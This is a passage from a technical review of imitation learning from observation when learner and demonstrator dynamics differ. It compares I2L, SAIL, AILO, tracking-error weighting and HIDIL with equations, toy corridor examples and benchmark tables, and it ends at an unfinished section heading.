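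I2L can outscore GAIfO without imitating the demonstrator well. The low-gravity ant scored 1,617 with I2L and 594 with GAIfO, but the demonstrator scored 4,800 under normal gravity. The ant with stiff joints reached only 1,145. Part of the shortfall could come from the new dynamics, which may limit how well any ant can walk.

The dense ant is an exception because the change in density seems to have caused little trouble. GAIfO did slightly better there than it did without a mismatch. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) also did well, although it failed in nearly all the other tests. BCO learns which action produces each transition in the learner's environment, then uses those actions to copy the demonstrator's transitions. Its success suggests that the dense ant can make most of the demonstrator's transitions by using different forces. In that case, a buffer of feasible substitutes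 offers little advantage.

Gangwani and Peng also gave the demonstrator's actions to the original versions of GAIL and AIRL. Despite this extra information, both generally did worse than I2L when the dynamics differed. This is good evidence that recorded actions are much less useful in an environment with different dynamics.

The experiments provide less evidence about which part of I2L is responsible for its advantage. I2L differs from state-only GAIL in using a Wasserstein critic as well as a buffer, and Gangwani and Peng did not test a policy that receives the critic's output directly as its reward. They did vary the buffer size on Half-Cheetah under low gravity, and found that a single trajectory worked well and that storing 50 did little harm. I2L may therefore need only one good trajectory from the learner at a time, at least for a repetitive gait.

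### Where the algorithm departs from its bound

The bound concerns state–action pairs, but the demonstrations contain no actions, so the critic compares only states. The distance between two state distributions can't exceed the distance between the corresponding state–action distributions. Using the state distance can therefore make the penalty too small, and the resulting objective may not be a lower bound.

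This departure probably helps the learner, because a critic that also compared actions would penalise a heavier robot for the larger torques it needs to reproduce the demonstrator's movements.

For simplicity, Gangwani and Peng also omit a term from I2L's buffer update. With f held fixed, the surrogate should maximise 𝔼ᴮ[f] − L · W, but the update uses only the distance W. An update can therefore lower the objective even though it makes the buffer resemble the demonstrator more closely. With L = 1, for example, an update that reduces W by 0.1 and the average of f by 0.3 lowers the objective by 0.2. Keeping 𝔼ᴮ[f] might be worse, since it favours trajectories that already have high values under f, and those values were learned from the current buffer.

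The constant L is unknown, but it doesn't affect the buffer update once the other term is gone, because multiplying W by a constant doesn't change which buffer is closest. Gangwani and Peng argue that L is small if f is fairly smooth, and that one can absorb it into the learning rate. But L depends on f, which keeps changing, and the AIRL step does nothing to keep L small.

In theory, L could be very large. When AIRL's discriminator is optimal and the learner matches the surrogate, f(s,a) equals the log-probability of the surrogate's action. The surrogate is five recorded trajectories with continuous actions, so a perfect fit would put narrow spikes at the recorded actions and very low values between them. The bound would then give almost no information about the demonstrator. A small network and a few gradient steps per round presumably keep f much smoother.

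Gangwani and Peng measured how tight the bound was during training, using assumed values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for L. The gap generally narrowed as the buffer improved. The calculation required an expert's state–action distribution, which they obtained by training a separate expert in the learner's environment. In the tests with mismatched dynamics, this expert was a different agent from the demonstrator. The measurements therefore suggest that the buffer moved towards competent behaviour under the learner's dynamics, but they don't show that the bound was tight for the demonstrator.

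They also tracked the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance between states in the buffer and states in the demonstration. The estimate typically fell during training. This is more direct evidence of imitation than the return is, although an imperfectly trained critic can underestimate the distance.

The function f that I2L learns always describes the surrogate, which is the buffer of the learner's own trajectories. If those trajectories are mediocre, f gives high values to mediocre actions. Even if they are excellent, f mostly reflects which actions worked in the learner's environment.

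### Waiting for a better trajectory

I2L can store only trajectories the learner has already produced. The buffer starts empty and first fills with trajectories from an untrained policy. The learner imitates the best of these, and the randomness in its policy sometimes produces a slightly better trajectory, which enters the buffer and becomes part of the next target. Once the learner matches the buffer exactly, the log-ratio reward is zero everywhere, so any further progress depends on a better trajectory arising by chance.

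Indirect imitation works well if small variations lead gradually towards the demonstrator's behaviour, but it can fail if the learner has to behave worse before it can improve. In the tests without a dynamics mismatch, the learners trained for 5 million steps, or about 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps. If the current policy produced the necessary movement in one run out of 50,000, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 per cent.

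I2L scores each trajectory with an average over the whole run, which can make the search harder. A run that starts very well but then spends a long time on the ground may score below one that is mediocre throughout. State-only GAIL rewards each state separately, so it could reinforce the good start. The average also doesn't directly penalize ending early. If a run stops when the robot falls, a short run through familiar states can score well until the critic learns to give those states lower values.

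### A later comparison

Two years later, Gangwani and colleagues tested I2L again when they introduced AILO, a successor that trains an intermediary policy instead of storing trajectories. They added a humanoid to the four original bodies and doubled joint friction instead of tripling it. For every body except the humanoid, the demonstrations contained only 50 state transitions. They also included VAIL, which matches single states and limits the discriminator with the variational bottleneck.

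Averaged over the five bodies, the returns as a share of the demonstrator's were:

| Learner's environment | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | Reinforcement learning on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double mass | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Double friction | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Half gravity | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

I2L was best or joint best in five of the 15 tests and AILO in seven. On the four original bodies, I2L beat GAIfO in seven of 12 tests, compared with ten of 12 in the earlier study. The change could be due to the milder friction, the smaller demonstrations or a stronger version of GAIfO, whose discriminator now had a gradient penalty. VAIL beat I2L in five tests and tied with it in one, which shows that state matching with a well-regularised discriminator can compete with I2L without a buffer.

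The heavy ant was again an exception, with GAIfO scoring 0.69 and I2L 0.48. The humanoid results varied more. Under half gravity, I2L scored 0.45, well above GAIfO and VAIL and also above the 0.32 from training on the true reward. With extra friction, I2L scored 0.33 and VAIL 0.65. I2L's standard deviation over six runs was more than 0.2 in both cases, so neither of its scores is precise.

Gangwani and Peng co-authored this comparison, so it isn't independent. The original code and demonstrations are public in the repository *RL Indirect imitation*. They tested the code with PyTorch 0.4.1, from 2018, so anyone repeating the experiments may need to update the code first.

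The ant under half gravity was among the cases where I2L fell furthest short of what the learner's body could do. I2L scored 0.13, the best of any imitation method, while reinforcement learning on the true reward reached 0.75. These scores don't show whether the learner never produced a good trajectory to store or whether the demonstrated states led the critic to prefer the wrong trajectories.

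## Next-state guidance: state alignment and advisor policies

I2L can make progress only when the learner produces a better trajectory. Two other methods for setting B suggest an action at every step. SAIL, Liu and colleagues' state-alignment method, predicts the state the demonstrator would enter next and finds an action to reach it. AILO, Gangwani and colleagues' method, trains an "advisor" policy to choose actions whose results resemble the demonstrator's steps. Both methods combine these suggestions with a reward that covers whole trajectories.

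### Proposing the next state

SAIL's proposals come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns the current state s into a probability distribution over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution into a predicted next state, f(s). Training uses pairs of consecutive demonstrated states and maximises

𝔼[log p(s'|z)] − β KL(q(z|s)‖p(z))

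where q(z|s) is the distribution of codes for state s and p(z) is a standard Gaussian. The first term favours accurate predictions. The second keeps the codes noisy, so neighbouring states get overlapping codes and nearly the same prediction. The weight β sets the balance.

When a network gives neighbouring states the same prediction, predicting states instead of actions helps a learner that has drifted off course. Suppose the demonstrator walks along a straight line, one metre per step, and the learner is 20 centimetres to the left of the line. A network that predicts actions would output "one metre forwards", which leaves the learner 20 centimetres off. A network that predicts states would output the next point on the line, and the action that leads there also corrects the error.

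Liu and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with 50 demonstrations and no change of dynamics. Before any reinforcement learning, a policy based on the VAE's predicted states scored 7,102 at β = 0.1, compared with 4,760 when an ordinary network predicted the states. The noisy codes did not help when the VAE predicted actions instead. That version scored 231 at β = 0.1 and 3,307 at β = 0.001, compared with 4,813 for ordinary behaviour cloning.

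### Inverse dynamics models

SAIL turns the proposed state into an action with an inverse dynamics model g(s,s'), a network that predicts which action leads from s to s'. When the two agents' dynamics differ, SAIL trains this model on transitions from the learner's environment, without using the demonstrator's actions. The first transitions come from random actions and later ones from the learner's policy.

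Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, analyse this combination for agents with the same dynamics. A next-state model v(s'|s) and an inverse model h(a|s,s') together define a policy:

π(a|s) = Σ h(a|s,s') v(s'|s), summed over s'

With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, this is exactly the demonstrator's policy. If v is exact, the policy's error, measured by KL divergence, is at most the inverse model's error. Morin and colleagues argue that learning an inverse model often takes fewer recorded actions than behaviour cloning because the inverse model is simpler and less random than the demonstrator's policy. A robot's joints follow the same physics whatever the task, while the demonstrator's policy may depend on a complicated goal.

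The guarantee fails when v describes the demonstrator and h describes the learner. By Bayes' rule,

h(a|s,s') = P(s'|s,a) π₀(a|s) / Σ P(s'|s,b) π₀(b|s), summed over actions b

where P is the learner's dynamics and π₀ is the policy that collected the data. If no action leads from s to s', this is zero divided by zero. A neural network will still output an action, but nothing in its training data determines which one.

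In the three-square corridor, SAIL works only if both the VAE and the inverse model generalise well. The demonstrator jumps from A to C, so the VAE proposes C when the learner is on A. The inverse model was trained on steps from A to B but never from A to C. If the squares have numerical positions, it will probably generalise to "move right", which is correct. Once the learner reaches B, the VAE must propose a sensible next state from a square the demonstrator never visits.

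Inverse models can also go wrong when several actions produce the same transition. For example, a wheel may reach the opposite orientation by turning 180 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise. A network trained to minimise squared error would average the two actions, and the wheel would not turn. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends either a model that can represent several possible actions or an explicit rule for choosing among them. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) states the underlying assumption more strongly, saying that different state–action pairs must lead to different next states.

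Random movement also produces poor training data for complex tasks. A robotic hand that moves its fingers at random will rarely pick anything up, so its inverse model learns little about grasping. *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020) therefore trains the inverse model and the policy together, so that improvements in each provide better data for the other. SAIL's later updates to its inverse model have the same purpose.

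### SAIL's reward and objective

The inverse model's answer defines a preferred range of actions, which Liu and colleagues call the policy prior:

p_a(a|s) ∝ exp(−‖(g(s, f(s)) − a) / σ‖²)

The prior is a Gaussian centred on the proposed action. SAIL sets σ = 0.1, so if the policy has the same variance as the prior, moving one component of its average action 0.1 away from the proposed action adds 1 to the KL divergence from the prior. SAIL first trains the policy to imitate this prior, so the learner already has some skill when reinforcement learning begins.

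The reward comes from a Wasserstein critic φ, trained with a gradient penalty. In a run of T steps, the reward for moving from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is

r(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = [φ(sₜ₊₁) − 𝔼ᴱ[φ(s)]] / T

If φ is optimal, the expected total reward is minus the Wasserstein distance between the two agents' states. If φ in the corridor is 0 on A, 1 on B and 2 on C, the demonstrator's average φ is 1.8 at γ = 0.9. The learner therefore gets a reward of −0.8/T for entering B and 0.2/T for entering or staying on C.

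SAIL combines the two parts in PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The policy maximises

𝔼[min(wÂ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)] − λ KL(π(·|s)‖p_a)

Here w = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) is the factor by which an action's probability has changed since the last update, and the clip function keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Â, calculated from the Wasserstein reward, estimates how much better the action is than the policy's average. The KL term keeps the policy close to the proposed actions, and λ is the weight on that term.

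The proposed action targets only the next state, while the reward accounts for the rest of the run. Suppose the demonstrator jumps over a ditch and the learner has to use a bridge a few metres away. The inverse model may send the learner towards the ditch. The reward can favour the bridge, because crossing it leads to more demonstrated states later, but the KL term still penalises every step of the detour, so the learner may never take it if λ is large.

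### Evidence for using both parts

When Liu and colleagues tested the two parts on HalfCheetah and a humanoid, the combination beat either part alone. All three versions started from the same pre-trained policy, so the differences arose during reinforcement learning. However, the demonstrator and learner had the same dynamics. The closest evidence for changed dynamics comes from a test of β on an ant with twice the normal density:

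| β | Score after pre-training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 259 | 282 |
| 0.15 | 1,150 | 1,503 |
| 0.1 | 1,219 | 5,208 |
| 0.05 | 988 | 4,851 |
| 0.01 | 741 | 1,921 |
| 0.005 | 321 | 399 |
| Ordinary network, no VAE | 359 | −62 |

At the two best settings, reinforcement learning raised the score more than fourfold, so the initial proposals were far from sufficient. But the inverse model also improved during this stage, and the table doesn't separate its effect from the reward's.

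The proposals still mattered a great deal, since the same reward achieved little when they came from an ordinary network or a badly tuned VAE. Liu and colleagues recommend β between 0.01 and 0.1, but at 0.01 the final score was less than two-fifths of the best. A designer might find it hard to choose β without a true reward to check against.

### Results on altered bodies

In the main tests, the demonstrators were a standard ant and a standard swimmer. The heavy and light ants had twice and a tenth of the normal density, and the disabled ant had front legs three-quarters of the normal length. The heavy swimmer had 2.5 times the normal density and the light one a twentieth. The disabled swimmer had one segment lengthened and another shortened. The returns were:

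| Learner | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeavyAnt | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| DisabledAnt | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| LightAnt | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
| HeavySwimmer | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| DisabledSwimmer | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| LightSwimmer | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |

SAIL scored highest in four of the six tests. Liu and colleagues say it led in all six, but in their figures, behaviour cloning scored higher on the light ant and AIRL scored higher on the heavy swimmer. SAIL's largest advantages over cloning were on the heavy and disabled ants. On the light ant, the demonstrator's actions evidently still worked well, and SAIL lost useful information by not using them.

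The heavy ant scored 91 per cent of what the demonstrator earned with the standard body. But the change may have been milder than the name suggests, because the appendix lists "two times of original gear of the armature" for this ant as well as the doubled density. If that means the motors are twice as strong, they would move the doubled mass in nearly the same way as the original motors move the standard body.

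The comparison with GAIL and AIRL is weak evidence about changed dynamics, because both also failed on the standard ant. With 20 demonstrations and fewer than a million steps of interaction, GAIL scored 314 there and AIRL scored −586, while the demonstrator scored 6,191. Behaviour cloning is the more informative baseline for the ants because it scored 5,424 in the same test. The comparison did not include GAIfO or I2L.

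In a more extreme test, an ant learned to cross a U-shaped maze by imitating the path of a point mass. Horizontal position was the only part of the state that the two agents had in common, so the VAE proposed a position for the ant to move to. The inverse model then computed an action from the ant's full 30-dimensional state and this two-dimensional goal. After a million training steps, the ant reached the other side in 80 per cent of its attempts. The designers had specified which two state variables to match, so the algorithm didn't have to discover what the bodies had in common.

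### AILO's advisor

SAIL looks for an action that leads to a particular state, even if no such action exists. AILO instead compares the results of actions the learner can take. On the diagonal grid, for example, a good advisor moves up or right, because either move leaves the learner one unit from the demonstrator's next square, while moving down or left leaves it 2.2 units away.

If both agents' dynamics were known and deterministic, the advisor could simply minimise this distance. For unknown or random dynamics, Gangwani and colleagues begin with a probability-based objective:

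max over π_a: 𝔼[log ρᴱ(s,s')], with s from ρᴱ(s), a from π_a(a|s) and s' from Pᴸ(s'|s,a)

The advisor starts from a demonstrated state, takes an action in the learner's environment and scores the resulting transition by how common it is in the demonstrator's behaviour.

Under mismatched dynamics, this score can be minus infinity for every advisor. In the corridor, the learner on A can stay or move to B. The demonstrator does neither, so both transitions have a density of zero, and log 0 is minus infinity. The objective averages over all demonstrated states, so one such state makes the average minus infinity. Even staying on C, where the learner can do exactly what the demonstrator does, then doesn't raise the advisor's score.

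AILO therefore replaces the log-density with a score that falls gradually as a transition moves away from the demonstrated ones:

max over π_a: 𝔼[score(s,s')], with s, a and s' drawn as before

### Support estimation with RED

The score comes from a technique that Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Random Expert Distillation*, or RED. It estimates the support of a distribution, meaning the set of points with positive probability. RED starts with a neural network whose weights are random and stay fixed, and trains a second network to predict the first one's output on demonstrated data only. The prediction should be accurate near those data and poor elsewhere. The score is

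score(x) = exp(−c ‖prediction(x) − target(x)‖²)

where c is a positive constant. It is close to 1 for demonstrated points and approaches 0 as the prediction error grows.

For example, suppose the fixed function is x², the only demonstrated points are 0 and 1, and the trained function must be a straight line. The best fit is y = x, which matches x² at both points. With c = 1, the score is 1 at both points, 0.94 at 0.5, 0.57 at 1.5 and 0.02 at 2. The score rises toward the demonstrated points, so it can guide the learner even at points the demonstrator never visits.

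Wang and colleagues used RED on state–action pairs as a fixed reward for imitation under shared dynamics. They derived it from kernel methods that provably recover the support, but the neural version has no such guarantee. A point outside the support can have a small prediction error by coincidence. A powerful enough trained network could also reproduce the fixed one everywhere, giving every point a score of 1, but they found that this didn't happen in practice with ordinary gradient training.

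AILO applies RED to state transitions. Gangwani and colleagues tested the resulting score by training on 50 demonstrated transitions and then adding noise to the next states. The score was near 1 without noise and fell gradually as the noise increased. This shows that the score responds to distance from the demonstrated transitions, but not that the highest-scoring feasible step is the best one for the task.

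Fifty transitions is also little data for RED. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED's performance suffers when demonstrations are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) says that RED may struggle when the initial policy is far from the demonstrator. In both papers RED served as the policy's reward, whereas AILO uses it only to compare single steps, which is probably easier.

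Support estimation does not account for how often the demonstrator makes each transition. If the demonstrator turns left at a junction 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent, both turns should score close to 1, so the advisor's objective favours neither. The original log-density objective is instead highest for an advisor that always turns left. Gangwani and colleagues say that with shared dynamics the optimal advisor takes the demonstrator's actions, but this may not hold if the demonstrator's behaviour is random.

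### Training the learner on the advisor's actions

The advisor learns what to do in demonstrated states, but a learner following it soon ends up elsewhere. On the grid, a single move up or right takes it off the diagonal. AILO therefore trains a separate learner to match the distribution ρᴱ(s) π_a(a|s), which pairs the demonstrated states with the advisor's actions. With f as a reward, the objective is

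min over f, max over π: H(π) + 𝔼ᴸ[f(s,a)] − 𝔼ᴬ[f(s,a)]

where 𝔼ᴬ averages over the pairs of demonstrated states and advisor actions. The reward network f gives high values to these pairs and low values to the learner's. Because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, the learner can also learn to return to demonstrated states after leaving them.

Gangwani and colleagues argue that matching is easier here because the advisor and the learner share an environment. The actions suit the learner, but the share of time spent in each state still comes from the demonstrator, and the learner may be unable to match it. In the corridor, the target is 10 per cent of the time on A, moving right, and 90 per cent on C, staying there. Any learner that reaches C must spend time on B, so no policy can match this target. I2L's buffer doesn't have this particular problem, since the learner has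 visited every state in it.

Training the advisor directly would require placing the learner in each demonstrated state to try out actions. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that this is impossible when the agents' limbs have different lengths, because it would mean deforming the robot. AILO avoids such resets by reusing transitions from the learner's ordinary runs. It weights each one by

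[ρᴱ(s) / ρᴸ(s)] × [π_a(a|s) / π(a|s)]

so that the data represent the demonstrator's states and the advisor's actions. A discriminator between the two agents' states provides the first ratio.

These weights can become very uneven. If the demonstrator spends 20 per cent of its time in a state and the learner 1 per cent, the first ratio is 20. If the advisor is also three times as likely as the learner to choose the action taken there, that transition has a weight of 60. A demonstrated state that the learner never visits contributes no data, so the advisor has to generalise from other states. If the learner explores poorly, the advisor can therefore learn poorly and give the learner poor guidance.

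### AILO's results

Gangwani and colleagues used the same 15 tests for AILO as for I2L. The table gives AILO's return as a share of the demonstrator's, with the result of reinforcement learning on the true reward in brackets:

| Body | Double mass | Double friction | Half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.57 (0.67) | 0.82 (1.06) | 0.63 (0.78) |
| Walker | 0.50 (0.72) | 0.78 (1.13) | 0.81 (0.93) |
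| Hopper | 0.67 (0.65) | 0.77 (0.76) | 0.84 (0.86) |
| Ant | 0.65 (1.04) | 0.19 (0.83) | 0.02 (0.75) |
| Humanoid | 0.07 (0.48) | 0.78 (0.71) | 0.26 (0.32) |

AILO scored higher than GAIfO in 11 of the 15 tests and higher than I2L in eight, with two ties. It beat VAIL in 11, tied in three and narrowly lost in one. All of these methods used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and AILO, GAIfO and VAIL also shared a network design and gradient penalty, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. But Gangwani and colleagues didn't test AILO with another score in place of RED, so their results don't show how much RED contributed.

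The low-gravity ant and the heavy humanoid barely learned to imitate, although both could do much better with the true reward. The other imitation methods failed in these tests too. One possible reason is that the learners rarely came near the demonstrated states, which would have left the advisor with little useful data. Gangwani and colleagues mention only that progress was slow within their training budget.

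They also increased the mismatch on Walker by raising the ratio of the learner's mass or joint friction to the demonstrator's, starting from 1. Both AILO and GAIfO got worse as the ratio grew, but AILO declined more gradually. The test covered only Walker, where AILO already had a large advantage over GAIfO at double mass (0.50 to 0.13).

AILO needs a separate learner because the advisor performs much worse when run by itself. On the heavy Half-Cheetah, the advisor reached 0.19 of the demonstrator's return and the learner reached 0.57. Across the nine tests on Half-Cheetah, Walker and Hopper, the advisor averaged 0.30 and the learner averaged 0.71. The advisor has much the same weakness as behaviour cloning, since small errors take it to states where its training gives no guidance.

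BCO, which clones actions inferred by an inverse model, averaged 0.14 in these nine tests, and the advisor scored higher in seven. Choosing an action by its result may therefore work better than using an inverse model to infer actions for transitions the learner can't make, though the two methods differ in other ways. BCO again did well only on the heavy ant, where it scored 0.73 and AILO scored 0.65.

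### What each method needs and what it leaves behind

Neither method needs the demonstrator's actions, but both need consecutive demonstrated states, because an unordered set of states wouldn't show where the demonstrator went next.

| | SAIL | AILO |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the learner's dynamics | Inverse model | None |
| Data before imitation begins | Random movement by the learner | None from the learner |
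| Source of suggested actions | VAE and inverse model | Advisor |
| Reward during training | Wasserstein critic on states | Adversarial reward on state–action pairs |
| Fixed parts left after training | Next-state model | RED score |

SAIL is the more natural choice if an accurate inverse model is available or easy to learn, as it may be for a robot arm that records its own joint positions. AILO does not need an inverse model, but it depends on estimated weights and on exploration near the demonstrated states. Both methods need extensive interaction with the learner's environment.

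Like SAIL's critic, AILO's reward network changes throughout training, so neither method produces a reusable reward. Burnwal and colleagues point out that separate modules can still be useful later. If the robot changes but the task doesn't, a designer can keep SAIL's next-state model and retrain the inverse model. The next states it proposes would still reflect the demonstrator's speed and reach, so many might be infeasible for the new robot.

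The RED score is fixed and comes only from the demonstrator's data, so a designer could train a new policy on it from scratch. But the score is nearly the same for every demonstrated transition, so if the demonstrator paused at the start, the policy could earn the maximum by pausing forever. AILO avoids this by limiting the advisor to one step from each demonstrated state instead of adding up the score over a whole run.

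### Later methods that plan states first

Later work also combines suggested actions with a matching reward. In *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023), Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues present MAAD, which uses an inverse model to infer likely actions for the demonstrated transitions and keeps the learner's policy close to them. The reward can come from a discriminator or from optimal transport. Unlike SAIL, MAAD has no network that proposes new states. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) also uses imitation to transfer a policy between environments, and trains its discriminator on state transitions instead of actions.

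Robotics systems now commonly separate the choice of states from the choice of actions, a design that the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls "predict first, then act". An early example, UniPi, generates a video of the task and uses an inverse model to infer an action from each pair of adjacent frames. According to the survey, later systems tend to predict more compact representations than full video. *Planning as Descent* (2025) trains its planner only on state trajectories and trains its inverse model separately on recorded actions, so errors in the inverse model can't distort the planner.

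A good plan helps only if the inverse model can carry it out. *TC-IDM* (2026) compares inverse models by replaying plans on real manipulation tasks. One, AVDC, drifted over time and failed almost completely on the hardest tasks, while another, AnyPos, still had some success. The comparison measures how accurately the models carry out plans, but doesn't test plans from an agent with different abilities.

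In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) address that problem with a feasibility check that SAIL lacks. People demonstrate a task with a hand-held gripper, and an inverse model of the robot suggests an action for each movement. A forward model then predicts where this action would take the robot. If the prediction is far from the demonstrated position, the movement is probably infeasible. In the corridor, the inverse model might suggest "move right" for the jump from A to C, and the forward model would predict that this leads only to B.

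The FABCO system uses the result to warn the demonstrator, through colours on a screen or vibrations in the handle, and to exclude infeasible movements from training. In a test with 15 people, the robot had to insert a peg while avoiding an obstacle. It succeeded in 90 per cent of trials when the demonstrators had both kinds of feedback, 78 per cent with colours only and 66 per cent with vibrations only. With BCO and no feedback, it never succeeded.

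Much of this improvement may come from better demonstrations, since the feedback taught people to stay within the robot's workspace. Practice may also have helped, because everyone gave the demonstrations without feedback first. The approach requires a demonstrator who can try again, which rules out existing recordings. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* works with fixed recordings and estimates feasibility from transitions the robot has already made.

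## Reducing the weight of states the learner cannot reach

SAIL and AILO use every demonstration in full, including states the learner's body prevents it from reaching. Other methods change the target so that the learner concentrates on states it can reach.

Deleting the unreachable states is not enough. In the corridor with a barrier in front of C, a learner that matched only the shares of A and B would linger on A, because the target would no longer show that the demonstrator was heading for C. Some methods therefore discard whole demonstrations instead of single states, and others keep a task reward alongside the restricted target.

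### Weighting demonstrations by tracking error

Discarding demonstrations makes sense when there are many of them and some suit the learner better than others. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm putting a book on a partly filled shelf. The demonstrator has seven working joints and moves sometimes over the books already there and sometimes around them. The learner has three working joints and can only go over the books. If it tries to follow a route around them, it may hit them.

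To find out which demonstrations the learner can follow, Cao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a tracking policy in its environment. The policy starts where a demonstration starts. Its reward at each step is minus the distance between its own state and the demonstrator's state at the same step. A demonstration ξ then gets the weight

w(ξ) = exp( (−Σₜ γ_fᵗ ‖sₜ − sₜᴱ‖ − C) / σ )

where sₜ is the tracking policy's state and sₜᴱ the demonstrator's. C is the highest discounted reward on any demonstration, so the demonstration that the learner tracks best always gets a weight of 1. The constant σ sets how fast the weight falls as tracking gets worse. The final learner trains with GAIfO, which draws demonstrated transitions in proportion to the weights of their trajectories.

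Suppose the learner in the three-square corridor can move only to adjacent squares, with γ_f = 0.9 and σ = 1. It can perfectly track a demonstrator that walks from A to C. If the demonstrator jumps, the learner is one square behind for one step, so the discounted error is 0.9. The weights are 1 for the walk and exp(−0.9) = 0.41 for the jump.

The score measures how well a policy can track a demonstration from the beginning, because the learner may be unable to reach some of the demonstrated states. A simpler score, which places the learner in each demonstrated state and measures how close it can get to the next one, would miss this problem. If a 100-step route includes one impossible jump over a ditch, the other 99 steps could each look feasible. A policy that has to start from the beginning gets stuck at the ditch, and its tracking error keeps growing. All the transitions in a trajectory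 share one weight for a similar reason, because a learner that has fallen behind does badly on later steps that may be easy in themselves.

The discount γ_f stops these accumulated errors from making every infeasible demonstration look equally bad, but it also shrinks errors that occur late. With γ_f = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, a one-unit gap that lasts from the first step adds 9 to the error, while the same gap starting at step 50 adds only 0.05. A demonstration that becomes impossible halfway through a long run can therefore keep nearly its full weight.

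### Results with mixed demonstrators

Cao and colleagues tested the weights on four simulated bodies, each with four demonstrators. Two had dynamics fairly close to the learner's. The other two had very different dynamics but supplied more than 90 per cent of the demonstrations. The average returns over five runs were:

| Body | GAIL | SAIL | ID-Feas | Tracking weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 | −3 | 48 | 74 |
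| Walker2d | 261 | 19 | 227 | 3,144 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,444 | −603 | 2,594 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | 3,010 | −7 | 1,916 | 3,330 |

The tracking weights performed best on all four bodies, but by a wide margin only on Walker2d. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the differences from ID-Feas, an earlier method that judges feasibility with an inverse dynamics model, were not statistically significant. SAIL failed on all four bodies, and Cao and colleagues suggest this was because it followed the unsuitable demonstrations more strictly than GAIL did.

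The researchers composed the datasets so that imitating everything would fail. This is a fair test of filtering but gives little evidence of how often real collections look like this. In the book task, five of the 48 demonstrations came from the three-joint arm itself, so the weights only had to pick out demonstrations from an identical robot. The method did this well enough to beat the others on a real arm.

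The tracking stage took about 500,000 steps of interaction on the simulated bodies, compared with 70 million for the imitation that followed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the weights only filter out infeasible demonstrations. If the demonstrator is less capable than the learner, its demonstrations are all feasible and get high weights, even where the learner could do better.

### Allowing the learner more time

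Tracking error also penalises a learner for being slow. In the five-square corridor, the fast robot is on squares 0, 2 and 4 after zero, one and two steps, while the slow robot needs four steps to reach square 4. The slow robot's discounted tracking error is 3.25. With σ = 1 and a second demonstration that the slow robot can track perfectly, the fast robot's run gets a weight of 0.04, even though the slow robot can follow the whole route.

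A more tolerant comparison gives the learner several steps to reach the next demonstrated state. Jiang, Pang and Yu, in *Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (2020), take this approach in HIDIL. The learner trains only in a simulator whose dynamics are wrong, and then has to act in the demonstrator's environment without any practice there. In the simulator, its reward is

r(sₜ) = max over h from 1 to H: log D(sₜ, sₜ₊ₕ)

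where D is a discriminator that is high for the demonstrator's pairs of states. The demonstrated pairs also span up to H steps. With H = 2, the slow robot earns a high reward on square 0 because it reaches square 2 two steps later, and again on square 2 because it reaches square 4. It earns little on squares 1 and 3, which the demonstrator never visits. A discriminator on consecutive states would give it almost nothing until it was waiting at the doorway.

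HIDIL also has to turn these simulated states into real actions. Unlike the other methods here, it needs the demonstrator's actions, which it uses to train several inverse models that predict the action leading towards a state up to H steps ahead. At each real step, the robot runs the simulator forward for H steps, picks the future state that the discriminator scores highest, and takes the action that the inverse models predict will lead towards it. Where their predictions differ, the demonstrations are probably a poor guide, so those pairs of states get less weight when the discriminator is trained.

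Jiang and colleagues changed the gravity, friction or density of four simulated bodies by factors of 0.5, 1.5 and 2. They left out cases in which the demonstrator did badly. With ten demonstrations and H = 5, HIDIL averaged 78.1 per cent of the demonstrator's score. A one-step version, which compared only consecutive states, averaged 64.8 per cent, and behaviour cloning averaged 55.0 per cent. The gain over the one-step version comes from the longer horizon and the uncertainty weights together. With H = 5, HIDIL rates a detour of six steps no better than one of 60, because both exceed the horizon.

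*Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2019) trains a discriminator to compare each state with a randomly chosen earlier state from the same run, at least three steps before in the experiments. The agents crossed small grid worlds, some moving one square at a time and others always jumping further, like a knight in chess. When the demonstrator and learner had no moves in common, a discriminator that compared consecutive states identified the learner from its moves alone, and the learner's success rate never exceeded 5 per cent. Learners trained with the longer, random intervals usually did much better, because the distance between two squares then reveals less about how an agent moves.

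Single states also worked well in many of these cases. They did worse on the map where the agent could see everything, because the discriminator could memorise the demonstrated layouts. With unlimited demonstrations, they did almost as well as the random intervals. The random intervals therefore seem to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, at least in these grids.

### Weights from the robot's own experience

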